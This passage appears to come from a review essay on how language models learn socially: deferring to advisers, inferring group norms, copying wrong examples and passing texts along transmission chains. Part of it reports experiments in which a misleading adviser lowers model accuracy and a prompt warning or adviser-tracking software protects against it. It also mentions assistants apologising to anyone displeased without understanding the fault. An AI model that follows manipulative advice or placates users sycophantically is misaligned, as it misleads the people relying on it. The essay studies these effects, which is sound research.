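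$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,\bigl(P(\text{helpful} \mid v) - \lambda\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls the speed of learning. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and the model rates a suggestion −0.47, the average for bad advice. The calculated chance that the adviser is helpful is then about 0.26, and $\lambda$ falls only to 0.44. The software follows the adviser instead of the model's own choice only if $\lambda$ exceeds an estimate of the model's own ability, which was around 0.7.

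A cautious newcomer with that rule will usually ignore advice, and the results suggest that it did. The table combines the reported averages to show the net effect on the solve rate, compared with having no adviser. It also includes a simpler remedy, a warning in the prompt that the advice may be manipulative.

| Condition | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −40.6 | +19.9 |
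| Warning in the prompt | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Software that tracks the adviser | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The software protected the models mainly by blocking advice, both good and bad. Hussain and Nielbo's prompts had shown much the same trade-off with majorities. Two of the three kinds of task consist of a single decision, so the adviser had no time to build a reputation. The exact figures are also uncertain, because there were only 4 browsing tasks and 10 of each other kind. A longer series of tasks with the same adviser would test the method more fairly and show whether models trust the adviser less after several bad tips, even without the software.

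### When the record and the label disagree

The studies so far show models a person's title or track record, but none gives the better title to the person with the worse record. That test would settle whether a model defers more to credentials or to results. Some related experiments narrow down the answer.

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models decided over 12 rounds how far to trust a source that was right 80% of the time. The prompt described the source as Black, as white or without mentioning race. Claude Opus began by trusting the Black source at 0.90 and the white one at 0.82, while two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet began by declining most reports, whatever the description. By the last four rounds, the gap between Black and white sources was below 0.02 in all four models, and trust had reached 0.74 to 0.80 in the three that had declined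 most reports at first. The track record had almost completely displaced the label, but race is an easy label to displace because, unlike a medical degree, it gives no information about accuracy.

A label is harder to override when it seems relevant to competence. In another part of Guan's experiment, the better forecaster explained his method. When he said he read a marked post in the water, GPT-5 gave him 11.5 points more than his rival on questions about natural causes, such as the one about the goat pens. When he said a river spirit told him, GPT-5 gave him 4.7 points less than the rival, although he still had 18 correct forecasts to the rival's 10. The other five models also rated him lower when he cited the spirit, but four of them still favoured him over the rival. GPT-5's response is partly defensible, because the log is about the river and a man who credits a spirit for his forecasts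 may well be a poor judge of fevers. Guan did not report the same comparison for new river forecasts, where the log should count most.

Models can also follow a source whose stated record gives them no reason to. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told Gemma and Qwen models how often a predictor was right and which of four options it had picked. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing and should have no influence, while one that is right 0% of the time rules out whatever it picks. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both conditions. Weighing evidence cannot explain this, and respect for authority does not explain it well, because a source that is always wrong gives no reason for respect. Simply having an option's letter in the prompt probably makes a model more likely to answer with it, as seemed to happen in Zhu and colleagues' conformity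 tests. Any study that measures deference by how often a model repeats a hint includes some of this effect, and needs a worthless source as a control.

When preschoolers faced a similar conflict, a speaker's past mistakes influenced them slightly more than a confident manner did. Models follow a track record more consistently than these children did when they are given a clear log and no conflicting cue. When the record is given only as a percentage, they can ignore what it implies, and an odd description of someone's method can reduce his credibility more than his successes increased it. The closest match to the preschoolers' situation would be an expert who has been wrong before.

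Guan's village would need only a small change for that test. The prompt could introduce the forecaster with 10 correct answers as a hydrologist and the one with 18 as a goatherd. A sensible reader would start out expecting more of the hydrologist and then let the log correct that expectation. If $m$ is the accuracy that a description suggests, and the description counts for as much as $n$ observed forecasts, then after 20 weeks with $k$ correct the expected accuracy is

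$$\frac{mn + k}{n + 20}.$$

Suppose the reader expects a hydrologist to be right 80% of the time and a goatherd 50%, and each description counts as much as 10 forecasts. After the reader takes the log into account, those expectations become 60% for the hydrologist and 77% for the goatherd. The hydrologist stays ahead only if each description counts as much as more than about 27 forecasts, which is more than the whole log contains. A model that still favored the hydrologist's forecast for next week's river would therefore be giving the title more weight than the evidence. Favoring the goatherd would match the behavior of preschoolers, who side against a confident speaker who keeps getting things wrong.

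## Experiments on inferring norms and copying demonstrations

The three-year-olds who objected to how a puppet moved a snail shell had inferred a rule that nobody had stated and that they could not have known beforehand. A language model can learn thousands of existing norms and still be unable to infer a new one this way. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well models predict existing norms. They paired 37 behaviours, such as flirting, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating of every scenario.

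The estimates were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the average than that. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points and did better than at least 98% of the participants.

This comparison favors the models, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own opinions. A man who hates dogs in bars will give them a low rating even if he knows most people don't mind. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings of appropriateness mostly reflect what their society accepts, but agree that a fairer test would give people the same task as the models. The models also made some odd mistakes. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, while GPT-4.5 gave it 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 2.35. When one model misjudged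 a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction.

Even so, GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios, so text evidently contains most of what Americans think about behaviour on buses and at family dinners. People have written about these norms for generations, and predicting them doesn't require the ability to join a group and work out a rule that nobody has written down.

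### How much one person's behaviour should count

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray across the room to a return station. The diner may enjoy tidying up, or the cafeteria may have a norm of returning trays. Watching more diners helps the visitor decide which, because desires vary between people while a norm applies to everyone there.

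Suppose the visitor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a norm. A diner returns the tray with probability 0.9 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. After $k$ diners have each independently returned a tray, the probability of a norm $N$ is

$$P(N \mid k) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9^k}{0.2 \times 0.9^k + 0.8 \times 0.3^k}.$$

This gives 43% after one diner and 87% after three. But diners might all return their trays just because the station is next to the exit. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on norms among language models, stresses that a norm requires expectations both about what others do and about what people ought to do. Sanctions are good evidence of the second kind, since people rarely scold someone for departing from a mere habit. Suppose that when a diner leaves a tray behind, someone complains half the time if there is a norm and 2% of the time if there isn't. The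 visitor's estimate then changes as follows.

| What the visitor sees, in order | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One diner returns a tray | 43% |
| Two more diners return trays | 87% |
| A fourth diner leaves a tray behind | 49% |
| Someone tells the fourth diner off | 96% |

People reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about a tray left in a restaurant and about litter dropped in a street. In both cases, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again if an onlooker then objected. For littering, people's judgements correlated at 0.93 with a Bayesian model that included both norms and desires, and at 0.77 with a model that included only desires. The two models did equally well on the tray story.

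With the visitor's two likelihoods, a child who is 87% sure of a norm after seeing a single act must have started from a different prior, about 69%. The three-year-olds who protested after one demonstration behaved as if their prior were this high, although they let most opportunities to protest pass. A plausible explanation is that they expected there to be a right way to handle the object and took the adult's deliberate act to be it. They can't have had a high prior for a particular rule about snail shells, because children who saw the same movement happen by accident hardly ever protested.

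Another possibility is that the act seemed to need explaining, since few people push a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood for no reason. If the probability of the act without a norm is 0.03 instead of 0.3, a single demonstration raises the probability of a norm from 20% to 88%. Either way, the child infers a norm from one demonstration, while the visitor would need to see several diners, or one diner and a complaint.

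### Joining a group chat

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether models can pick up a norm in an online group chat, where the model can send a message, react with an emoji or stay silent. In one scenario, students are reacting to their exam results, and the group answers bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy, but the model isn't told about this norm. If it offers condolences, the other members might ignore it, mock its phrasing, post a disapproving emoji or say directly what it did wrong.

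The 14 norms come in opposing pairs. For example, another group of students would expect sympathy and object to the jokes. A model that behaves the same way everywhere will therefore fit into one group and offend the other. In some scenarios, another member breaks the norm and gets a reaction before the model first acts. Jacniacki and Bilski sampled 200 combinations of event, norm and sanction and ran each five times with each of six models, for 1,000 chats per model. Gemini 3 Flash played the other members and judged the transcripts.

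The researchers measured how often a model made a repair within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising, retracting what it had said or changing its tone. They also tested whether models learned from other members' conduct. For every chat in which the model broke the norm at least once, they counted how often others had demonstrated the norm before the first breach and calculated what share of the model's later actions were breaches. If a model learns from demonstrations, more of them should go with a smaller share of breaches, giving a negative correlation.

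| Model | Repair after a sanction | Correlation between demonstrations and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the first two correlations differ significantly from zero. The repair rates are weaker evidence of norm learning than they look, because an apology counts as a repair, and an assistant may capitulate by apologising to anyone who seems displeased, without having worked out what it did wrong. Models made repairs 80.4% of the time after direct criticism but only 61.4% after mocking imitation, so they probably missed some of the irony.

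The correlations have a different problem, because even a model that had learned nothing could produce a negative one. If a norm happens to suit a model's usual manner, the model will tend to break it late, after many demonstrations, and seldom break it again. The same problem could have affected the four models with correlations near zero, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result for Claude and Gemini. A better test would compare chats in which another member got a reaction early on with chats in which nobody did, because the researchers controlled how much evidence the model saw in each.

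The opposing pairs show how much a model's usual manner affects whether it follows a group's norm. Models followed the norm 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address but only 64.3% of the time when it used formal address, and all six showed this gap. They also did better in groups that expected long answers than in groups that expected short ones. A prior in favour of informality is sensible, since most group chats are informal, but it still affected the models' responses when the whole group used formal address.

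SCENE's norms are also familiar. Plenty of groups joke about bad news, and models have been trained on many such conversations, so a model only has to recognise which known kind of group it has joined. Jacniacki and Bilski describe their scenarios as free of role-play, but they give each model a first-person briefing with a persona. A model that adapts may be simulating a student who fits in.

### Norms that no text describes

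Researchers have to invent norms to rule out the possibility that a model already recognizes them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model on a grid representing a café, shop or similar setting, with five to nine other agents. The model has errands to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has one of 50 arbitrary norms, which might forbid a certain door or require people to queue in a zigzag. Agents can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then marks the offender for one step.

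The model spends 200 steps in the community and writes down its current idea of the norm at each step. At least one other agent breaks the norm during this time, so the model has a chance to learn from someone else's mistake. Li and colleagues then keep the model's final description unchanged and test the model on new errands, in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. They chose test episodes in which the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a model that took that route would fail.

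The best model finished its errands without breaking the norm in 55.3% of test episodes. The models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sometimes changed their behaviour after getting a red X themselves, but they learned little from watching other agents act or get one. Additional training on the task hardly helped. The three-year-olds, by contrast, inferred a norm from another person's behaviour without first being corrected.

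This seems to conflict with the finding that Claude and Gemini adapted to other members' conduct in a group chat. The most likely reason for the difference is that NormGym's norms are new to the model. If a model already knows that some groups use titles and others don't, two or three messages are enough to show which kind of group it is in. But a customer walking to the left of a table is consistent with many possible rules, and the model has to think of the right one before it can weigh the evidence for it. NormGym also requires spatial reasoning, unlike SCENE, and this may explain some of the failures.

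In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used invented norms in conversation, a setting that should suit language models better. Two agents running on GPT-5 Nano and a weaker newcomer, Gemma 3 4B, discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. The hidden norm might require every message to contain a lightning-bolt emoji, or to use the made-up word "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's latest message breaks the norm, the others withhold their reasoning and give only an unhelpful reply. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the questions go on. Learning the norm benefits the newcomer because the others' reasoning improves its answers.

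In the simplest version, the newcomer had a record of its last ten discussions. Its instructions told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage, but did not mention a norm. The newcomer hardly ever learned a norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. A version using Claude Sonnet also mostly failed to follow the norms.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a "normative module", a second model that rewrites each message before the newcomer sends it. They tried four designs:

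- Direct Edit shows the second model some transcripts and asks it to make the message match the patterns in them.
- Infer + Edit has it describe the norm in a sentence or two, then edit the message to fit that description.
- Contrastive has it compare the messages of agents who follow the norm with the newcomer's rejected ones.
- Theory of Mind has it estimate what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

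On average, messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time when the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best design, at 61.4%. Infer + Edit did about as well with Gemma (63.3%) but far worse with GPT-5 Nano (11.9%) and Qwen (5.9%). So the smaller models were much better at making a message look like the others than at stating the rule and applying it. Infer + Edit can fail at either step, because a wrong description leads to a wrong edit.

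Success also depended on what the norm required. Messages followed a norm of including a check mark 79.0% of the time, but a norm of using the word "true" exactly twice only 5.9% of the time. The paper's full table gives lower figures for both, 54.5% and 4.6%. A model might recognise the second norm but fail to follow it because it has to keep count while it writes, so the compliance rate alone can't show whether a model failed to notice a norm or failed to carry it out.

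Other differences are unrelated to understanding norms. With Direct Edit, Qwen began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time, although the two rules are identical apart from the word. With the Contrastive module, Qwen never followed a norm that required a star emoji. That module's editing instructions require plain text with no special characters, which conflicts with such a norm. The Contrastive module's scores are therefore a poor measure of what its models had inferred.

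The version without a module is the fairest comparison with children, who also got no hint that there was a rule to find. The modules included instructions to look for conventions, and the Theory of Mind design also called for particular attention to small tokens and emoticons. A model that succeeds with such instructions has some ability to infer norms. The newcomer without a module had a strong incentive to infer the norm but didn't, which suggests that it lacked children's readiness to look for one.

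Schmidt and colleagues measured protest in children, but none of these studies measured it in models. A newcomer in *NormGym* can only move or wait, so it cannot object when someone else breaks the norm. Even perfect compliance would not show whether a model expected others to comply or had only learned to avoid being penalized.

### Copying examples that are wrong

Overimitation is copying too much. Its first analogue in language models came from prompts with false examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models, now long out of date, tasks such as classifying text as positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 40 labeled examples. The labels were correct in one condition and consistently wrong in another, so that every positive text was labeled "negative" and vice versa.

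Across 14 sets of tasks, the language model GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. When a task had more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label used in the examples, so the lower accuracy was not just due to random errors.

Some of this copying is reasonable. A user who labels 40 cheerful texts "negative" may want the labels swapped, and a helpful program would swap them. GPT-J was also about 15 points less accurate with random labels, which follow no rule, than with correct ones, but some of that gap may come from losing the benefit of good examples rather than from copying bad ones.

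Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens, which reads a prediction from each layer of a model. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar after correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13, then diverged sharply. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after incorrect examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered it after correct examples by only 1.5 points.

Much of the loss in accuracy came from a few attention heads, components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text as it processes the current one. The researchers scored each head by how much more strongly it attended to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one than to the labels of other items. They call a head a "false induction head" if it has a high score and also makes those labels more probable, because it will copy a wrong label onto a new item. Removing the five highest-scoring heads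 from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads had little effect.

These heads were chosen using only a toy task with the labels "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal", but removing them also helped on other tasks, so they seem to be part of a general mechanism for copying from context. Most of the 11 models were base models, so learning to predict text is enough to produce this mechanism.

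To show a social learning bias like children's, a model would need more than a mechanism for copying. It would have to copy some sources or some kinds of action more than others. The examples in these prompts have no author, and the heads respond to whether two items are alike, regardless of who labelled them.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues tested overimitation directly by adding pointless habits to their debates. One agent might always write in lower case while another uses many exclamation marks, even though the only norm is to include a smiley face. The newcomer can ignore the habits without losing access to the discussion. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied at least one habit.

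The models that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case, the module correctly identified the norm, which required a lightning-bolt emoji, but also inferred that every response must include a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". It invented a purpose for each, such as using the star to mark secondary points in lists. The modules that attended to sanctions copied less than the others but still copied some habits.

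A Bayesian learner should have been able to drop these habits. If an agent leaves out the star and still gets full replies, that is strong evidence that the star is optional, just as it is evidence against a norm about trays when someone abandons a tray and nobody complains. Yiu and colleagues' account of models as transmitters of culture predicts the models' failure to drop the habits.

But several features of the test inflate the result. Direct Edit instructs the model to match the communication patterns in the transcripts, so a model that copies habits is following instructions. The Contrastive module instructs the model to give the minimal rule, so the overimitation that remains there is stronger evidence. Wynn and colleagues also report that many models copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but copying any one of several habits counts as overimitation, while there is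 only one norm to follow. And "side" is a common English word that a newcomer might use anyway, a problem that Lyons and colleagues addressed in children with a comparison group.

Copying everything can also be sensible if a newcomer isn't sure which of four habits matters and each is as easy to copy as adding an emoji. Wynn and colleagues therefore ran a version in which copying the habits would leave the newcomer little room for its answer. They limited its messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the other agents habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet.

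Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with nearly every module and model. Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, lost more than half of its score on each. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even though it hurt their performance. That is the most likely explanation, especially since the models that had copied most before also had the largest drops. But they inferred the copying from lower scores rather than counting sonnets. Transcripts full of verse might also have made the real norm harder to find, which would lower scores even if the newcomer copied nothing.

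They contrast this with a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a material cost. No children took part in the debates, so the comparison is between two very different tasks. Children are also not always so selective, since those in Lyons and colleagues' study copied despite a warning. The evidence better supports a difference in what copying depends on. Children copied less when there was a material cost or a visibly unconnected part, but the models made little use of comparable information, which was that some agents skipped a habit without being shut out.

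## Transmission-chain experiments

A habit that a model copies can spread further if someone else learns from the model's output. Researchers study this spread with transmission chains, in which each participant receives the previous participant's output and passes on a new version, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in *Remembering* (1932), and researchers in cultural evolution later revived it to find out which kinds of content people keep when they retell something. They use the term "content bias" for a tendency to keep some kinds of content more than others.

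*From Storytelling to Facebook* tested 1,080 British people in chains of three, which it describes as a standard length. Half of the chains started from a short story with a negative, disgusting or threatening detail, such as a hospital outbreak that probably came from contaminated faeces. The other half started from the same story with a neutral detail instead. Because only that detail differs, it must be the cause of any difference in how the stories are passed on.

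Chains make small biases easier to see because the losses compound. Suppose each reteller keeps a bad event with probability 0.9 and a good event with probability 0.8. A small experiment with a single retelling could easily miss that difference. After ten retellings, 35% of the bad events remain but only 11% of the good ones, so a bad event is more than three times as likely as a good one to remain.

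*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. The language given to the first learner varied unpredictably, and later learners gradually eliminated this variation, although each had only a weak bias against it.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that, under certain conditions, a long chain of learners settles on whatever the learners expected before they saw any evidence. This expectation, called the prior, can be inborn or come from earlier experience.

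Imagine a chain of people learning a made-up language. Adjectives come either before the noun (rule A) or after it (rule B). Every learner starts out 80% sure of rule A. The previous speaker then says one phrase, which follows that speaker's own rule 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the learner's new probability for A:

$$P(A \mid \text{phrase fits } A) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.973$$

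$$P(A \mid \text{phrase fits } B) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.308$$

The learner now adopts one rule at random, with these probabilities. Adopting a hypothesis in this way is called sampling from the posterior, where the posterior is the set of probabilities after the evidence. The learner then says one phrase to the next person. If the previous speaker used rule A, the chance that the learner also adopts A is $0.9 \times 0.973 + 0.1 \times 0.308 = 0.906$. If the previous speaker used rule B, the chance that the learner switches to A is $0.1 \times 0.973 + 0.9 \times 0.308 = 0.374$. With $x$ as the probability that a given speaker uses A, the probability for the next speaker is

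$$x' = 0.906\,x + 0.374\,(1 - x).$$

The probability of A stops changing when $x = 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) = 0.80$, which is the prior. If the first speaker uses B, the probability of A is 37% after one learner, 57% after two and 77% after five. A single step still looks like fairly faithful copying, because a learner whose predecessor used B is more likely to use B than A.

The result holds for any number of hypotheses. If the previous speakers' hypotheses $h$ already follow the prior, the data $d$ that they produce are distributed exactly as the learner expects. Averaging the learner's posterior over those data then gives back the prior:

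$$\sum_d P(d)\,P(h \mid d) = P(h).$$

Better data slow this process but do not change where it ends. If each phrase followed the speaker's rule 99% of the time, the chain would need about 11 learners to move halfway to the prior, compared with about one in the example above.

This conclusion depends on the learners sampling. If they instead always adopt the more probable rule, the result depends on how reliable the phrases are. When phrases are 90% reliable, a phrase that fits B makes B 69% likely, so every learner adopts whichever rule the phrase fits. In the long run, the chain then uses each rule half of the time, and the 80% prior for A has no effect. When phrases are only 70% reliable, A remains more probable whatever the learner hears, so everyone uses A. This matters for experiments on language models because always taking a model's most probable output makes it behave more like these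 learners than like those in the theorem.

Learners must also share the same prior, know how reliable the phrases are, and get all their evidence from the previous speaker. If they also have independent evidence about the world, the chain no longer has to end at the prior. For example, if B is the true rule and each learner also hears one 90% reliable phrase from a native speaker, the long-run share of A falls from 80% to about 43%. Yiu and colleagues distinguish transmitting culture from seeking truth, and in this example the difference is measurable.

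*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites evidence that people behave roughly as the theorem predicts. In a 2007 experiment by Kalish and others, each participant learned the relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the chains converged on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first participant had seen. A chain of language models could reveal the model's expectations in the same way, but it would not show whether those expectations came from human text, post-training or the network's design.

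### Five human experiments repeated with ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT (9 January 2023 version, default settings) the materials from five earlier studies of people. In four of the experiments, they asked it to summarise a story, making it shorter and omitting information if necessary. They then gave the summary back with the same request, and repeated this once, so each chain had three steps. They ran five chains for each story and preregistered their predictions.

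The stories had the following content:

- A couple, Sarah and James, prepare a dinner for his boss. Some details fit gender stereotypes, such as Sarah having her hair done, and others do not, such as James vacuuming.
- A young woman flies abroad and has good luck, such as a move to business class, and bad luck, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold. Some events are ambiguous. She sees a young man take an old woman's bag, which could be theft or help.
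- A student called Nancy has an affair with her professor, asks for directions to a swimming pool and oversleeps. The text also explains how dry weather in Colorado leads to forest fires.
- Two invented creation myths contain many kinds of content, including biological impossibilities such as hairs that turn into spiders.

The fourth experiment in the series used reports on running shoes, a hair dye and an acne cream. The model received eight statements about each product. Two described a danger, two described a minor drawback and four were neutral. The model had to choose the seven that a friend would most need to know before buying, then six of those seven, and so on until three remained.

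To measure retention, Acerbi and Stubbersfield followed the original studies in dividing each story into small units of information, and recorded which ones were still present at each step, regardless of wording. One of the two researchers coded each summary, and a third person who did not know the predictions coded the stories again. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The product reports needed no coding because the model picked statements from a list.

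The table shows how much more of the favoured content the model kept, averaged over the steps of the chain.

| Content the model favoured | Compared with | Difference in share kept, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Goes against them | 5.8 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32.1 |
| Dangers of a product | Drawbacks and neutral facts | 52.3 |
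| Drawbacks of a product | Neutral facts | 7.0 |
| Negative, social or biologically impossible | Other content in the myths | 7.6 |

All of these differences are statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. The model also resolved most of the ambiguous events negatively. But the significance tests don't show that the results would hold for other stories. ChatGPT's summaries of the same story varied little, so five chains show only that the model treats this story consistently. The stereotype result is also small. The dinner story has 19 units that fit the stereotypes, so a difference of 5.8 points is about one unit.

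The largest differences have plausible explanations that do not involve a preference for gossip or fear. In the human study, separate chains passed on the affair, the swimming pool, the missed lecture and the forest fires. Acerbi and Stubbersfield combined the four into one text that begins by introducing Nancy and always ends with the affair. A good summary would leave out a paragraph about dry vegetation because it has nothing to do with Nancy. The affair may have been kept more often because it came last. For the products, choosing the dangers follows the instruction, because a friend who wants to buy a hair dye needs to hear about severe allergic reactions before hearing that the dye spreads easily.

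ChatGPT also kept significantly more of the gossip than of the ordinary social information, whereas the original participants had kept both equally well. From the first step, ChatGPT favoured details that fitted gender stereotypes, while people had at first favoured details that went against them and only later in the chain those that fitted. Most of the change happened in the first step for both ChatGPT and people, so the experiment shows a bias in summarising more than an effect that builds up along the chain.

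### A bias about content or a learned way of retelling

Psychologists usually trace human content biases to evolved habits of attention and memory. For example, ignoring a threat tends to do more harm than ignoring good news. ChatGPT has no evolutionary history of this kind. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people have preferentially passed on negative, social and threatening content for generations, which made it common in the text ChatGPT learned from. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of the field, goes further and interprets the result as a sign that the biases found in laboratories also exist in human culture at large.

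The bias could also have come from post-training. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT on human feedback, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield mention such training only for the later ChatGPT-4, and write that a model's bias can only come from its training material. If the people rating ChatGPT's summaries preferred those that kept the affair, the model could have learned that preference from their ratings. Comparing it with a base model would help show whether post-training caused the bias.

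Favouring a kind of content is also different from knowing how people retell stories. The training text contains a great many summaries in which the writer dropped the weather and kept the affair. A model that had learned this convention would produce the results in the table when asked for a summary, even if it showed no preference for social information when asked to recommend a book or list facts about a town. In the terms used for the other biases, it would be simulating a human reteller rather than showing a disposition.

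*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that people invented more than ChatGPT did, and that some people retold the story from another character's point of view. The study also had 1,068 human raters judge the emotions in both kinds of retelling, and these stayed stable along the chain. This appears to conflict with a bias towards negative events, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield had counted only what survived from the original, while the later study also included what the retellers invented. A reteller could keep most of the bad events and add enough cheerful ones to leave the overall mood unchanged.

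These results do not show whether models have biases about whom to learn from. The creation myths come from *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl et al., 2021), which tested both kinds of bias in people. ChatGPT's version of the experiment used the same stories but had no storytellers whose prestige could vary. Berl and colleagues point out that one-to-one transmission also cannot test for conformity, since a participant with a single predecessor has no majority to follow. Even in people, the biases they tested explained only about 11% of the variation in what participants recalled. Individual differences and circumstances, such as distraction, probably account for much of the rest.

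A chain could test selective trust if each participant received two versions of a story, one from a reliable source and one from an unreliable source, and the researchers tracked which source's details survived. With three or more versions per participant, it could also test conformity.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought later models would probably keep these biases, except perhaps the stereotype bias, because developers have little reason to consider the others harmful. Later experiments with newer models test this prediction only indirectly, because they used different texts and instructions and measured different things.

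### Fifty rewrites of the same text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains with six models, including GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and two models from Mistral. Each chain began with one of 20 human texts and ran for 50 steps. The model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. Five repetitions of each combination of model, task and text produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts. Software scored every text for toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, difficulty and length.

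They wanted to know whether different starting texts drift towards the same place, which researchers in cultural evolution call an attractor. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0.$$

If the slope $s$ is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at $I/(1-s)$, where $I$ is the intercept. They take this point as the attractor's position and $1-s$ as its strength. Suppose the line for positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1, has an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 should then be at 0.3 after 50 steps and 0.46 after 100, approaching the attractor at 0.5.

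The made-up language follows an equation of the same form, with an intercept of 0.374 and a slope of 0.532. Its fixed point is the learners' prior. Perez and colleagues avoid calling a model's attractor a prior because they do not want to assume that models have priors the way people do.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The first step often predicted later steps poorly. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one step, but the Llama's were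 much less toxic by the ninth.

An attractor's strength is harder to interpret than its position. If a program ignored its input and wrote a new text each time, the end of the chain would be unrelated to the start. The slope would be zero and the strength would be 1, the maximum, although nothing had drawn the text toward any position. Fifty rounds of "continue this text" come fairly close to that, because little of the original is likely to remain. The strong attractors in the open-ended tasks may therefore mainly reflect how quickly the original text's influence disappears. Their position would then be the average of what the model writes when its input doesn't constrain it.

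The open-ended tasks led to significantly more positive texts than rephrasing did. A general preference for negative content should have produced the opposite, so it is unlikely that the models prefer negative content regardless of the task. This result does not refute Acerbi and Stubbersfield, because a model can keep the bad events in a summary and still write cheerful new text, as the comparison of human and ChatGPT retellings also suggested.

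Perez and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral and the larger Llama 3. The attractors for toxicity and positivity were in similar positions in both versions, so those positions probably didn't come mainly from post-training. They suggest that developers may have filtered out much of the toxic text before training. Post-training did strengthen the attractor for toxicity. It also moved the attractor for length down and the one for difficulty up.

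### What a message loses between models

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used even longer chains to study which parts of a message survive. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash that it had received information from an AI agent and should share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. The table gives some of the results.

| What they measured | Original | After 100 steps |
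|---|---|---|
| Details present in a news article, out of 26 | 26 | About 9 |
| Length of the article, in words | 195 | About 50 |
| Gap between the most and least assertive of ten texts, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Viewpoints present in a text on data privacy, out of three | 3 | 0.91 |
| Versions of that text that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |

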